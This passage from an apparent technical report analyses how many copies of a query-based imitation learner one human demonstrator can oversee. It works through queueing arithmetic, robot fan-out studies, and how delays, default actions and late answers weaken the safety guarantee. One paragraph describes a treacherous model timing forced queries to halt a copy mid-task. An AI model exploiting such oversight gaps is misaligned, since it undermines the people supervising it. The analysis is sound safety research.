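| 13 | 12.7 | 1.2 | 10.1 | 16.9 | 4.0 | 135 |
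| 20 | 19.5 | 1.4 | 11.9 | 41 | 4.0 | 240 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 440 | 4.0 | 1,440 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 12 | 4,940 | 4.0 | 14,940 |

Z and S affect the number of working copies only through their ratio, so the operator can use the table for other running times by scaling all the times together. The working columns for S = 15 also roughly apply to a demonstrator who takes five minutes per answer but is on duty only eight hours a day while the copies run around the clock. She averages one answer every 15 minutes, so at most four copies can be working on average.

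These are long-run averages, and a short trial can give much better results. If 100 copies start work at once, about 65 are still working after half an hour, 44 after an hour and 16 after three hours. An operator who stopped the trial after 30 minutes might conclude that one demonstrator could support well over 50 copies.

The formulas also assume that the copies' queries are independent. Copies that share a posterior may all become unsure about the same new kind of case at once, which makes waits longer for a time.

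So far, only the copy that sent the query stops. The safety theorem for a shared posterior, as proved, requires more: every copy must stop until the answer is in. This turns out to be less wasteful than it sounds. With N copies at work, the first query comes after Z/N minutes on average, and then all of them stop for S minutes. The average number at work is therefore

N × Z/(Z + N × S).

This is 6.2 for 13 copies, compared with 10.1 if the others carry on, and 10.7 for 100 copies, compared with 12. Both arrangements have the same upper limit, Z/S, and with many copies, most would be blocked anyway. The operator still pays for 100 copies to get the work of fewer than 11, but no query waits in line, and every decision uses all the answers so far.

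### Faster copies and uneven answers

An operator who runs the copies faster to get more work from one demonstrator also lowers the saturation point. If the copies in the main example run 100 times as fast and meet the same kinds of case, Z falls from 60 minutes to 36 seconds and the saturation point from 13 copies to 1.12. Even a single copy is then blocked 89% of the time.

Speeding up the copies doesn't change the most work the system can do. Suppose a copy at the original speed makes one decision a minute, and so 60 per query. The demonstrator gives at most 12 answers an hour, which allows at most 720 decisions an hour at any speed. One fast copy makes about 643, slightly more than the 608 that 13 slow copies make together. One fast copy can therefore replace 13 slow ones, and it loses less to waiting in line. But once the demonstrator is always busy, getting more work done requires more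 decisions per query, shorter answering times or another demonstrator.

Uneven answering times make waits longer even if the average stays at five minutes, because one long answer holds up every copy that asks while the demonstrator is busy with it. With 13 copies, the response time would be 13.6 minutes if every answer took exactly five minutes and 16.9 minutes if answering times were exponential. If one answer in ten took 25 minutes on average and the rest took under three, the response time would be 22.2 minutes, and 9.5 copies would be working, compared with 10.6 when every answer takes exactly five minutes.

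*Analysis of a two-node closed queueing cyclic network with one non-exponential node* (Maddah and El-Taha, 2017) shows, however, that uneven repair times do limited damage in a closed queue. In its example, one repairer looks after four machines, of which at most two run at a time and the others are spares. Each running machine breaks down after 2.5 average repair times. Replacing constant repair times with very uneven ones reduced the number of completed repairs by 15% and raised the average wait before a repair from 0.78 to 1.36 repair times. Making the repair times still more uneven had less and less effect. Even with infinite variance, the rate of repairs was only about 23% lower than with constant repair times, whereas in an open queue infinite variance makes the average wait infinite.

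Maddah and El-Taha call this behavior self-correcting. While the repairer is stuck on a long job, more machines stop, so fewer are left to break down and join the queue. With 100 copies, variation in the demonstrator's answer times no longer affects the average response time, because she is always busy and finishes 12 queries an hour either way. Shortening the longest answers seems worthwhile near the saturation point, but far beyond it, only a lower average answer time helps.

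### Experiments with one person and several robots

Researchers who study how people control robots reached nearly the same formula in a different way. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, how long it can work without attention. They also proposed measuring fan-out, the number of robots that one person can control at once. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, defined this number as a robot's activity time divided by the time a person needs to deal with the robot. Activity time runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. It corresponds to Z, and fan-out corresponds to Z/S.

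Olsen and Wood tested the formula in a simulated maze, where robots had to find ten targets. The simplest robots drove straight at a goal until they hit something, a second type bounced off obstacles, and the most capable planned a path around obstacles within sensor range. Eight people ran eight races each, competing for cash prizes because some participants in earlier sessions had made little effort. Each person had 18 robots, far more than anyone was likely to keep busy, and the measured fan-out was the average number of robots in motion.

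Fan-out was 1.46 for the simplest robots, 2.94 for those that bounced and 5.11 for those that planned. Activity times rose in nearly the same proportion, from 4.36 to 7.82 to 14.42. Dividing activity time by fan-out gives about 3 in all three cases, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is what the formula predicts if a person needs the same time for each robot, whatever its type. The test was indirect because Olsen and Wood could not observe how long people spent thinking about a robot and had to infer it from the formula.

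Another competition varied the robots' speed. Bouncing robots that moved five times as fast ran into trouble sooner. Their activity time fell from 13.54 to 4.04, and fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62. This agrees with the calculation for faster copies, though over a much smaller range of speeds.

Fan-out fell a little less than activity time, so the inferred time per robot also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attribute this to the time spent deciding which robot needs help and recalling what it was doing, both of which take longer when more robots are active. If the same holds for a demonstrator, S will rise with the number of copies. A queue can choose the next query for her, but she still has to take in a new case each time. A pilot with two copies doing related work could therefore give an S that is too low for 13 copies with 13 different clients.

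Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied what people fail to do in time. They start from the formula (neglect time + interaction time)/interaction time, which has the same form as the saturation point (Z + S)/S. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. Each participant had one of four levels of computer assistance, ranging from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

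Drones that needed attention waited an average of 35 seconds while the person dealt with another drone, 82 seconds while the person worked out and sent a solution, and 264 seconds when the person was free but had not noticed the problem. When Cummings and Mitchell added these waits to the interaction time in their formula, the predicted number of drones per person fell by 36% with the most automated system and by up to 67% with the others. People whose computer pointed out future busy periods did badly, apparently because they became absorbed in rearranging the schedule and neglected drones that needed them at that moment.

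With three people at each level, the exact percentages mean little, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge. Their revised formula is also questionable because it lets the time a drone spends in line reduce the number an operator can handle at saturation, even though she spends that time usefully on another drone. Unnoticed problems do reduce that number, because they waste her time, and they caused most of the waiting here. If every query in the main example went unnoticed for five minutes while the demonstrator did nothing else, the formula would give 60/(5 + 5) + 1 = 7 copies instead of 13.

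An imitator should avoid much of this loss because it sends a query as soon as it is unsure, so the demonstrator does not have to watch for trouble. She can still be away from her desk or busy with something else, and S, as the report defines it, excludes these gaps. The operator should check how many answers she gives in an hour when a query is always waiting. If she gives 9 instead of 12, the calculation should use 60/9 ≈ 6.7 minutes in place of S.

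More recently, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, trace the formula's overestimates to neglect time, which they argue mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long a person believes it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and fan-out falls further below that limit as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. In their study, the two most common older models both predicted too many robots. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed in another test setting that the new model is more accurate.

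Each copy of the imitator decides when its run ends, so a demonstrator who mistrusts it does not shorten Z unless she can step in without a query. If she can, checking on the copies leaves her less time to answer queries. In his dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) also finds that people can handle more robots by commanding them in groups, but then see less of what each robot does and have less control over it.

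Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the main example, the demonstrator is busy 70% of the time with ten copies, and the response time is 11.6 minutes. Going from ten copies to 13 adds fewer than two working copies and leaves her busy 85% of the time. Her answers also train the imitator, so a tired demonstrator may do lasting harm, and ten copies seem a better choice than 13.

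### Adding copies as the imitator learns

As queries become rarer, Z grows and the same demonstrator can serve more copies. The fan-out experiments provide little evidence about this stage. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *Fleet-DAgger* that the vast majority of work on human-robot teams and their queues assumes that the robots do not learn.

The calculation itself is simple. If no copy were blocked, N copies would send N/Z(t) queries per minute, where Z(t) is the running time measured at time t. The demonstrator can answer 1/S per minute. The copies' full demand stays within her capacity as long as

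N(t) ≤ Z(t)/S.

This rollout rule allows one copy fewer than the saturation point. An operator who follows it adds copies only after the running time has risen, not when it is forecast to rise.

Suppose Z starts at 60 minutes and doubles about every 400 answers, while S stays at five minutes. The demonstrator works 40 hours a week, and the copies run only during those hours. At the limit she gives between 9.6 and 11.1 answers an hour, or roughly 400 a week, so Z doubles about once a week.

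| Week | Z in minutes | Most copies allowed, Z/S | Working copies at that limit | R in minutes at that limit | Copies at 70% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 12 | 9.6 | 15 | 8 |
| 2 | 120 | 24 | 20.5 | 21 | 16 |
| 3 | 240 | 48 | 42.9 | 29 | 33 |
| 4 | 480 | 96 | 88.6 | 40 | 67 |

The response time rises from week to week, even though the operator never breaks the rule, because the demonstrator gets busier, from 80% of the time in the first week to 92% in the fourth. If the operator runs only 70% of the allowed copies, the demonstrator is busy less than 70% of the time in every week, and the response time stays below 5/(1 − 0.7) = 16.7 minutes, the value for an open queue with the same full demand. Learning is then slower at the start. Eight copies produce about seven answers an hour, so the first 400 answers take 58 hours instead of 42.

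The table shows why adding copies beyond the limit can't speed up learning. The demonstrator gives at most 12 answers an hour, however many copies are waiting, so the pace of the rollout depends on how much each answer lengthens Z.

Weekly doubling is an assumption, and the real pace could be far slower. If queries declined only as fast as the theoretical limit does, each doubling of Z would take eight times as many decisions in total, and so four times as many answers. If 400 answers had brought Z to 60 minutes, reaching 120 minutes would take a total of 1,600 answers, or about four weeks of answering, and reaching 240 would take 6,400, or about 16 weeks.

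S may also change. If the imitator learns the easy cases first, the remaining queries will be harder. If Z doubles to 120 minutes while S rises from 5 minutes to 7.5, the limit rises from 12 copies to 16, instead of the 24 it would reach if S stayed the same. The operator therefore needs to measure both Z and S before each increase in the number of copies.

The rule also applies when Z falls. Suppose a new product brings unfamiliar requests in week four, and Z drops from 480 minutes to 240. With 96 copies still running, 48 would be working, and the response time would rise to four hours. If the operator paused half the copies, about 43 would still be working, and the response time would be 29 minutes.

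## Choosing what a copy does while it waits

At five in the afternoon, a client of the travel agency writes that a restaurant has canceled her table for that evening and asks for another at any price. The copy handling her request can't tell whether the demonstrator would book an expensive place at once or offer her a choice, so it sends a query. If each copy works for an hour between queries and each answer takes five minutes, the reply comes after about 17 minutes with 13 copies and after more than seven hours with 100. While it waits, the copy can stop, take a default action such as sending a holding message, switch to another task, or act on its best guess and let the demonstrator correct it later.

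Cohen and colleagues prove that, in any world, the true model probably never leaves the top set, queries become rare, and the imitator's own choices approach the demonstrator's. Their results about what then happens in the world also assume fairness, which a delay can break.

### The fairness assumption

Fairness here means that neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to the query record, which lists whether each action came from the demonstrator or the imitator. Cohen and colleagues point out that if the world does react to this record, events cannot unfold as they would have with the demonstrator in charge.

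Both of their results about events need fairness. One is that unlikely events stay unlikely. The other limits how far the probability distribution over courses of events with the imitator in charge can be from the distribution with the demonstrator in charge, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The limit grows as t^(2/3) over t steps, so the average divergence per step shrinks towards zero.

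The proof for unlikely events compares the probability of a sequence of events under the imitator with its probability under the demonstrator. Each probability is a product, with one factor for every action and one for every response of the world. In a fair world, the response factors are the same in both products, so they cancel. This leaves one ratio per decision, which is at most one plus the query probability and so never more than 2.

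If the world responds to a delay, its factors in the ratio no longer cancel. Suppose the client has a 1% chance of leaving the agency if she gets a reply within minutes, and a 20% chance if she hears nothing until midnight. Her departure would then multiply the ratio by 20, and nothing in the proof limits the size of this factor.

Counting a wait as an action could make the world fair again. If the travel agency's record includes waits, the client's response depends only on the actions in the record. *Let it Cook* (2026) treats waiting as an action for robots and game-playing agents, which learn when to do nothing for a while, for example while coffee brews. In some environments they could wait for over half of the task without doing worse. But a blocked copy waits whatever the models predict, whereas the rule lets a copy take an action by itself only with the lowest probability that any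 model in the top set gives that action. The copy could therefore leave an urgent email for seven hours even if the demonstrator would never do so.

Before starting any copies, the operator can measure the demonstrator's reply times for each kind of case. If she often takes 40 minutes over such emails when she handles them herself, a wait of 17 minutes is within her ordinary behavior, and the breach is probably negligible.

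The theorem compares the copies with a demonstrator who makes every decision for every client and never falls behind, which is a demanding standard when there are many copies. No real person could do that for the clients of 100 copies. Those clients might wait even longer without the copies, which is a good argument for running them, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

### When the delay matters

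A copy translating a contract due next week can pause mid-sentence for seven hours without the contract changing. Nobody responds to the pause, so fairness holds until the deadline is near.

In traffic, markets and medicine, the situation changes even if the copy does nothing. An order to buy shares at noon and the same order at two o'clock are different actions, even if the record uses the same word for both. A car that stops in its lane to ask a question affects every driver behind it, as driverless taxis did in San Francisco during a blackout in 2025. A patient may get worse while a copy waits to hear about a dose. Much office work is more urgent than the contract but less urgent than the patient. The client's email, for example, can probably wait 20 minutes but not until the evening.

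An answer can also become invalid because the situation changes while the copy waits. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls an action stale if it was valid for the screen the agent saw but a change in the screen has made it invalid by the time the agent applies it. If the client finds a table herself at half past five, the demonstrator's instruction to book one is stale. If such changes happen at random, once an hour on average, an answer that takes 17 minutes is still valid about 75% of the time, but one that takes seven hours is valid less than 0.1% of the time.

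The remedy in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* is a component that watches the screen and can void an action or restart the agent's reasoning from a newer view. It has to judge which changes matter, because irrelevant ones, such as a clock updating, happen constantly. A blocked copy could likewise keep reading its client's messages, add the important ones to the open query, and check the situation again before it acts on the answer. If the answer is out of date, the copy has to ask again, so it may never get a usable answer when the queue is long and the work changes fast.

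### Can asking make things worse?

In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy sketches a rule with fewer queries. The sketch explicitly assumes that querying the user can't turn safe behavior into unsafe behavior, an assumption Kosoy says "can and should be questioned". It is hard to dispute if answers are instant and the world is fair, because a query only hands the choice to the demonstrator. If answers are delayed, whether it holds depends on what can happen while the copy waits.

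Kosoy's assumption is weaker than fairness. A wait that only annoys a client violates fairness but puts nobody in danger. An operator who can't defend fairness for some kind of case may therefore still be able to defend the assumption by showing that the worst outcome of the wait would be tolerable.

Paul Christiano called the same issue one of the big open problems for this approach, asking whether it is safe to wait and defer, or whether all the aligned systems might block at the same time. Kosoy replied that people don't have to start by controlling trillions of robots, because a single AI project could first work out how to organize the world. That plan keeps the number of systems small, so it doesn't help an operator who already has many copies at work.

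Kosoy also noted in that discussion that "user takes action a" and "AI takes action a" are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference. Delay seems to allow such an attack. A single model in the top set can force a query by giving almost no probability to any action the other models predict. A treacherous model can't use this to make the copy take a harmful action, but it could determine when the copy stops, such as halfway through a sale of shares. The model would lose nearly all its weight once the demonstrator answered, so each such model could do this only about once.

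### Stopping

A copy that stops takes no action that the rule forbids. All the results that don't need fairness still hold, provided that the other copies sharing its posterior stop too. The results about events still hold if nobody notices the wait.

However, a copy that has picked a query must not pick again while it waits, though a programmer might think it harmless to let it try every few minutes in case it can now act. The rule picks at random between acting and asking. In the earlier refund case, the copy approved with probability 0.2, refused with 0.1 and queried with 0.7. If it picks again until it acts, it will approve two requests in three and refuse one in three, without ever hearing from the clerk. The table compares this with other options after picking a query. The clerk refuses with probability 0.10 if model A is true, and approves with probability 0.20 if model C is true.

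| After picking a query, the copy | Chance of refusal if A is true | Chance of approval if C is true |
|---|---|---|
| waits for the answer | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| picks again until it acts | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| refuses by default | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| acts on the weighted average of the models | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Only waiting keeps both numbers within 1.7 times the clerk's own, the limit that Cohen and colleagues prove for this query probability.

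A time limit on waits can have the same effect as picking again if the copy goes ahead once the limit passes. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for coordinating groups of agents, avoids this by keeping the question open when a wait runs out and not treating the missing reply as approval. It passes the question to a supervising agent, which can ask for clarification, assign the work to another agent, or drop the requirement if it is obsolete.

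### Taking a default action

In the restaurant case, the copy might tell the client that the agency has seen her message and is looking for a table. The demonstrator might do the same, but this reply may lead the client to stop searching for a table herself. If she does, and no answer comes until midnight, she is worse off than if she had heard nothing.

The imitator's guarantee does not cover the default action. It uses the models in the top set to limit how often a copy takes an action, but the operator chose the default without using those models. If refusing is the default in the refund case and A is the true model, the copy refuses eight times as often as the clerk. If the default is a holding message and the demonstrator never sends one, her probability of sending it is zero, so no multiple of that probability can bound the copy's. The default action does not change the copy's posterior.

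A default therefore needs its own safety argument that holds for the whole wait. Sending one holding message may be fine even if sending a fourth in the same evening is not. Kosoy makes the related point, about combining models, that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action came from a harmless hypothesis. The argument should also cover many copies taking the default at once. A hundred cars pulling over on the same street may block an ambulance, even though one car pulling over is rarely a problem.

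The choice is easier when every model in the top set gives a holding message a high probability, because the rule then already lets the copy send one by itself with nearly that probability. The operator can therefore include holding messages among the available actions from the start and let the demonstrator's answers show when she uses them.

### Switching to another task

While the copy waits for an answer about the restaurant, it could plan another client's trip for next month. For the first client, this is the same as stopping, and the same parts of the guarantee still hold. But the copy makes its decisions about the second trip without the pending answer, so the theorem does not cover them.

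AutoSwarm suspends only the work that needs the reply. It first checks that the agent due to answer is not waiting for that work, since otherwise both would wait forever.

The main drawback of switching tasks is that copies send more queries. A stopped copy can't ask anything else, which limits the backlog, but a copy that switches tasks soon reaches another decision it is unsure about. Suppose each of ten copies has two tasks and works on one whenever the other is waiting. With the same running and answering times as before, an average of 9.5 copies are at work instead of 8.4, but the average response time rises from under 12 minutes to 19. With 100 copies, the demonstrator is already busy all the time, so switching still leaves only 12 copies at work and raises the response time from about seven hours to almost 16.

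Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, find a further reason for extra queries when agents can also search for the answer themselves. In their model, several agents share one person, who is available only part of the time, and each task includes some work that does not depend on the information the agent is missing. An agent that still has such work to do may do better to ask at once, because the person can answer while it works, whereas a search would take up its own time. An agent with no such work left may do best to search old records first and ask only if that fails. In one example, one unit of this work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit still raised the expected number of answers from the person in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

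The imitator's rule doesn't let a copy choose when to ask, so this applies only if the operator adds a search tool. Their model also assumes that every answer is correct and that the other work is independent, though a second task for the same client often isn't.

### Acting now and accepting correction later

The copy could also book the restaurant it thinks the demonstrator would most likely choose, and leave the query open so that she can overrule it. The client gets a quick reply, but the copy has acted with a probability that the rule did not allow, so the guarantee no longer covers that step. In the refund case, acting on the weighted average leads the copy to approve 76% of requests where a clerk who follows C would approve 20%. If the copy takes an action the demonstrator would never take, there is no limit on how much more likely the resulting events become. A later correction can't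 restore the limit, because the first action has already had its effects.

The demonstrator's answers can still train the imitator, as long as she says what she would have done in the original situation. It is probably best not to show her what the copy did, since she may be inclined to agree with it.

In *human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano argues for acting without waiting for the human. Whenever his system needs human feedback, it predicts what the person would say and acts on the prediction. It consults the person only with a small probability, such as 0.001%, and the reply can arrive long after the decision. One person could then oversee thousands of machines and take as long as necessary over each reply.

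The scheme depends on good predictions of the demonstrator's choice, but a copy sends a query because its best models disagree, which is when those predictions are least reliable. Christiano's argument therefore seems to support acting without her in cases where the copy would not have asked anyway.

Copies can also repeat an error many times before anyone corrects it. Paul Christiano (2016) calculates in *Handling adversarial errors* that a learner that gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions makes each mistake an average of 99 times before the instance that someone corrects. Delay has a similar effect. If 100 copies each meet the same kind of case once an hour and the first answer takes two hours, they may make about 200 wrong decisions before it arrives.

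The delay will also grow, because copies that never stop form an open queue. With 100 copies, the demonstrator receives 100 queries an hour and answers 12, so the backlog grows by 88 queries an hour and the copies will never receive most corrections.

### A procedure for each kind of case

An operator can settle the choice in advance for each kind of case with four questions, taken in this order.

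1. *Will the situation stay the same until the answer arrives?* If so, the copy should stop. It can switch to another task if the demonstrator has time to spare and the operator limits the number of open queries per copy.
2. *Is the expected wait short?* It should be short compared with both the time in which the situation changes and the demonstrator's own reply time. The operator should look at the slow answers as well as the average, since with 13 copies about one in six takes more than half an hour. If even those are fast enough, the copy should stop.
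3. *Is there a default action with its own safety argument?* If the argument covers the longest likely wait and many copies at once, the copy should take the default and keep the query open.
4. *Can the copy fully undo its best guess before anyone relies on it?* If so, it can act provisionally, and the operator should record that the guarantee did not cover the step.

If the answer to all four questions is no, a person should handle that kind of case from the start, or the operator should run fewer copies to make the wait short enough. With 13 copies, the answer to the second question is yes for the client's email if she can wait about half an hour. With 100 copies, the answers to the first two are no, and so is the answer to the third, because a holding message might stop her from looking for a table herself. The copy could still reserve tables at two restaurants that allow free cancellation,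 as long as it can cancel them in time if the demonstrator has not answered.

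## Batching queries and learning from late answers

An answer is late if other copies make decisions between the query and the reply. Those copies use a posterior that does not yet include the answer, and some may send the demonstrator the same question.

Suppose an airline goes bankrupt, and over the next hour each of a travel agency's 100 copies hears from a client who holds a ticket. The copies can't tell whether the demonstrator would buy new tickets immediately or wait for a refund, so each one asks. A new query arrives every 36 seconds on average, so if the first answer takes five minutes, about eight other copies will have asked the same question by then. If the demonstrator spends that hour in a meeting, all 100 will have asked. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey of programs that choose which examples a person should label, warns that delay can cause such redundant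 requests. It says researchers commonly assume that labels arrive immediately, which may not be realistic in many applications.

### One new situation and 100 copies

If all 100 copies ask at nine o'clock and each answer takes five minutes, the average wait is 4 hours 13 minutes, and the last client hears back after 8 hours 20 minutes. If each model in the top set also predicts a definite choice, the first answer rules out every model that predicted the wrong one, and the imitator learns nothing from the other 99. A system that merges the queries and passes the first answer to all the copies gets every client a reply in five minutes.

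This works because the demonstrator would have made the same choice all 100 times. Passing on one answer goes wrong if she sometimes chooses differently in identical cases, as the refund clerk does. With the clerk's three models at their initial weights, 100 copies that meet the same kind of request at once will approve about 20, refuse about 10 and send about 70 queries. If model A is true, the clerk would refuse about seven of those 70. If she answers once and the system passes the answer on, all 70 clients have a 10% chance of being refused together. Each client still has the right chance of a refusal, but the clerk would almost never have refused all 70, so the result that unlikely events stay unlikely fails.

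A better way is to give the answer only to the copy whose query she picked, update the posterior, and let the other 69 copies decide again. If she approved, the query probability is now 0.1. About seven copies query a second time, and she answers those individually. Picking again was dangerous for a copy that had learned nothing new, but here the models agree much more than before. As long as the true model stays in the top set, the total probability of any action is at most the clerk's own multiplied by

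1 + 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 1.77,

compared with 1.7 if every copy waits for its own answer. (This follows from the same reasoning as Cohen and colleagues' limit, though they do not derive it.) If she refused, the models disagree as much as before, and she should answer another query before the rest decide again.

| Demonstrator's choice | Queries | Merged? | Answers she gives | Average wait | Longest wait |
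|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 100 | no | 100 | 4 h 13 min | 8 h 20 min |
| Always the same | 100 | yes | 1 | 5 min | 5 min |
| Random (first answer "approve") | 70 | no | 70 | 2 h 58 min | 5 h 50 min |
| Random (first answer "approve") | 70 | yes | 8 | 7 min | 40 min |

### A procedure for merging

1. *Group queries by what the models predict.* Two queries belong together if they offer the same actions and each model in the top set gives those actions the same probabilities in both cases.
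2. *Show the demonstrator one query from the group, with a list of how the others differ.* She can take any of them out and answer it separately.
3. *Decide how to use the answer.* If every model in the top set predicts a definite choice, the system can pass the answer to the whole group. Otherwise the remaining copies decide again on the new posterior.
4. *Count the answer once.* This holds however many copies use it.
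5. *Check a sample.* The demonstrator should answer some merged queries individually, without seeing the first answer.

The grouping rule guards against merging questions that only look alike. Two clients may write nearly the same email about the bankrupt airline, though one of them is flying to an operation next week. A program that compares the wording would probably merge the two emails. The models may keep them separate, because some of them predict that the demonstrator would treat the patient differently. If the true model is in the top set and all the models there predict the same treatment for two cases, the demonstrator would treat them the same. An operator who replaces the top set with a few trained networks loses this assurance, since all the networks may fail to account for the operation. The demonstrator should therefore still review the list of differences and the sample. If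 she checks 60 merged queries with predictable answers and all her answers match the group's, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 such queries would get a different answer.

Counting an answer more than once can do lasting damage. Suppose model C is true and alpha is 0.001, so the chance of ever losing C should be at most 1%. Suppose also that 70 copies are waiting for the same answer, and that a clerk who follows C has a 20% chance of approving. If the clerk approves and the system records 70 approvals instead of one, C's weight falls to about 10⁻⁴⁶, and restoring C would take more than 60 refusals in a row.

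### Answering in scheduled batches

The demonstrator could also collect queries and answer them at regular intervals. If queries arrive evenly, this adds half the interval to the average wait, so hourly batches add 30 minutes. In their review of earlier work, Cohen and colleagues mention LazyDAgger, a 2021 robot-learning method that makes a similar trade-off. It starts querying when the estimated error is high and continues until the error is well below that level. The person answers more queries in total but is interrupted less often.

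When there are few copies, sending queries on a timetable wastes much of their working time. In the main example, with 13 copies, hourly batches reduce the average number at work from ten to about seven and raise the response time from 17 minutes to about 50. Answering faster helps only a little. Even if the demonstrator answered each batch instantly, only 8.2 of the 13 copies would be working on average, because most copies stop during the hour and must wait for the next batch.

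With 100 copies, the demonstrator is always busy, so a timetable has almost no downside. If one answer settles five queries on average, hourly batches would keep about 52 copies at work instead of 12. This gain comes from merging queries, and when the queue is long she can do the same merging without a timetable by taking the next question and answering every query that matches it. Batches are most useful when she has other work to do, or when the operator wants to control the order in which answers reach the posterior.

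### Does lateness make the imitator less safe?

Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes that each answer updates the posterior before the next decision. The following argument suggests that late answers lead to extra queries but do not make the imitator more likely to lose the true model. The argument is new, and no outside expert has checked it.

Their proof shows that 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true model has a chance of at most alpha/w of ever reaching 1/alpha. The same limit holds when the answers are taken in the order in which the system adds them to the posterior, even if the queries were made in a different order, because an answer still does not raise this number on average. A copy that acts on an old posterior is using an earlier point in that sequence, so if the number stays below 1/alpha throughout, the true model was in the top set at that point too. The guarantee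 of 1 − alpha/w therefore holds however late the answers are, and a copy still never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would.

The extra queries arise because an old posterior usually keeps more rival models in the top set, and these disagree more. But a surprising answer can return a model to the top set, as a refusal does for model C, so the newest posterior sometimes has the larger top set. The safety argument does not depend on which is larger.

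The argument needs three conditions:

- a copy that has sent a query waits for its answer;
- the order in which answers reach the posterior does not depend on what the answers will be;
- the demonstrator answers as she would have at the time of the query.

Even then, the argument limits only how likely the imitator is to lose the true model, not how long the loss lasts. In the rare cases where the clerk's model C drops out, her refusals will eventually restore it. But while those refusals sit in a backlog, the copies keep approving requests she would refuse, so late answers make the damage worse.

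The same reasoning covers a system that updates its posterior only occasionally. Michael Cohen suggested this in passing in an online discussion, as a way to save computing, but did not work it out. In his version, the imitator would update less and less often but never stop. Suppose the system updates each time the total number of answers doubles. This suits work in which new problems have stopped arising. If an imitator needs 400 answers to learn a stable job, it will have used them all by the time it has 800. But if the airline goes bankrupt after 10,000 answers, the next update may be another 10,000 answers away, and until then every copy that meets the problem will ask about it.

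### How the conditions fail

Copies do not wait if the operator lets them act on a best guess, whether at once or after a time limit.

Answers can arrive in a misleading order even when the demonstrator is careful. Suppose the clerk has 20 open queries, and she clears the approvals first because an approval takes one click and a refusal needs a letter. If C is true and alpha is 0.001, four approvals in a row are enough to push C out of the top set. The chance that at least four of the 20 answers are approvals is 59%, so C will probably be gone before the first refusal is counted, although the guarantee was supposed to keep that risk to at most 1%. Two people who answer in parallel can cause the same problem without intending to, because the quick answers arrive first.

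*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) proves that shuffled independent draws from one distribution are still independent draws from that distribution, provided that the shuffle does not depend on the outcomes. The clerk's shuffle does depend on them, so the result does not apply to it. The demonstrator can still take urgent cases first, because urgency is part of the case and the models can see it.

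Scheduled batches can remove this bias. Each copy can act on its own answer at once, but the system waits to update until the clerk has finished the whole batch, so the order within the batch doesn't affect the posterior. The bias returns if the system updates before she finishes, for example if it updates tonight and she leaves the refusals for tomorrow.

The condition about the time of the query is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose a copy asks about the airline at ten, the government promises refunds at noon, and the demonstrator replies at two that the client should wait. Her reply is sensible, but she would have answered differently at ten, so recording it as her choice at ten may count against the true model. The system should record it as her choice at two, given everything she knew by then, and the copy should apply it to the situation at two. The list of models then has to include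 one that predicts how she answers late questions.

Her answers may also depend on each other. If the clerk is strict on some mornings and lenient on others, 70 answers from one morning carry little more information than a single answer. A model that treats the 70 as independent overcounts the evidence, just as a system does when it counts one answer 70 times. The proof covers such a clerk only if the list includes a model in which her strictness varies this way.

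### What lateness costs in queries

Joulani and colleagues study how delay affects regret, the reward that a learner loses compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Let G be the largest number of answers outstanding at any time, and f(n) the regret over n decisions without delay. If the situations can follow any pattern, the regret with delay is at most

(G + 1) × f(n/(G + 1)).

If the situations are independent draws from one distribution, delay adds only a term proportional to G to the regret bound. For example, if f(n) = √n, the regret over 10,000 decisions is at most 100 without delay. With 99 answers outstanding, the bound rises to 1,000 for arbitrary patterns, but only to about 200 for independent draws if there are two options and a wrong choice adds at most one unit of regret.

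Delay does the most harm when the situation changes only once per delay, because the answer about each situation then arrives after it has ended. One hundred copies that all meet a new case at once come close to this pattern. *Parallel Online Learning* (2011) reports from experiments that delay can quickly degrade learning when successive examples are similar, whereas tighter guarantees are possible when they are nearly independent.

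These results concern regret, so they apply to queries only by analogy. With independent cases, the number of extra queries should roughly equal the number still unanswered when the imitator has learned enough. The travel agency's 487 queries might become almost 600 with 100 copies. If new situations reach all the copies at once, each situation can cause up to 99 extra queries, which merging removes.

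Joulani and colleagues also describe BOLD, a method that adapts any learner designed for immediate answers. It runs several separate learners and gives each new decision to one that isn't waiting for an answer. If all of them are waiting, it starts another. The method needs only G + 1 learners.

Anyone who distrusts the new argument can use this as a fallback for the imitator. If at most three queries are open at once, four posteriors are enough for any number of copies. Cohen and colleagues' theorem then applies to each posterior without changes, provided that the list includes a true model of the answers the demonstrator gives to that posterior. The chance of failure rises to as much as 4 × alpha/w. The upper limit on the number of queries rises only by a factor of 1.6, the cube root of four, but the actual number could be four times as high.

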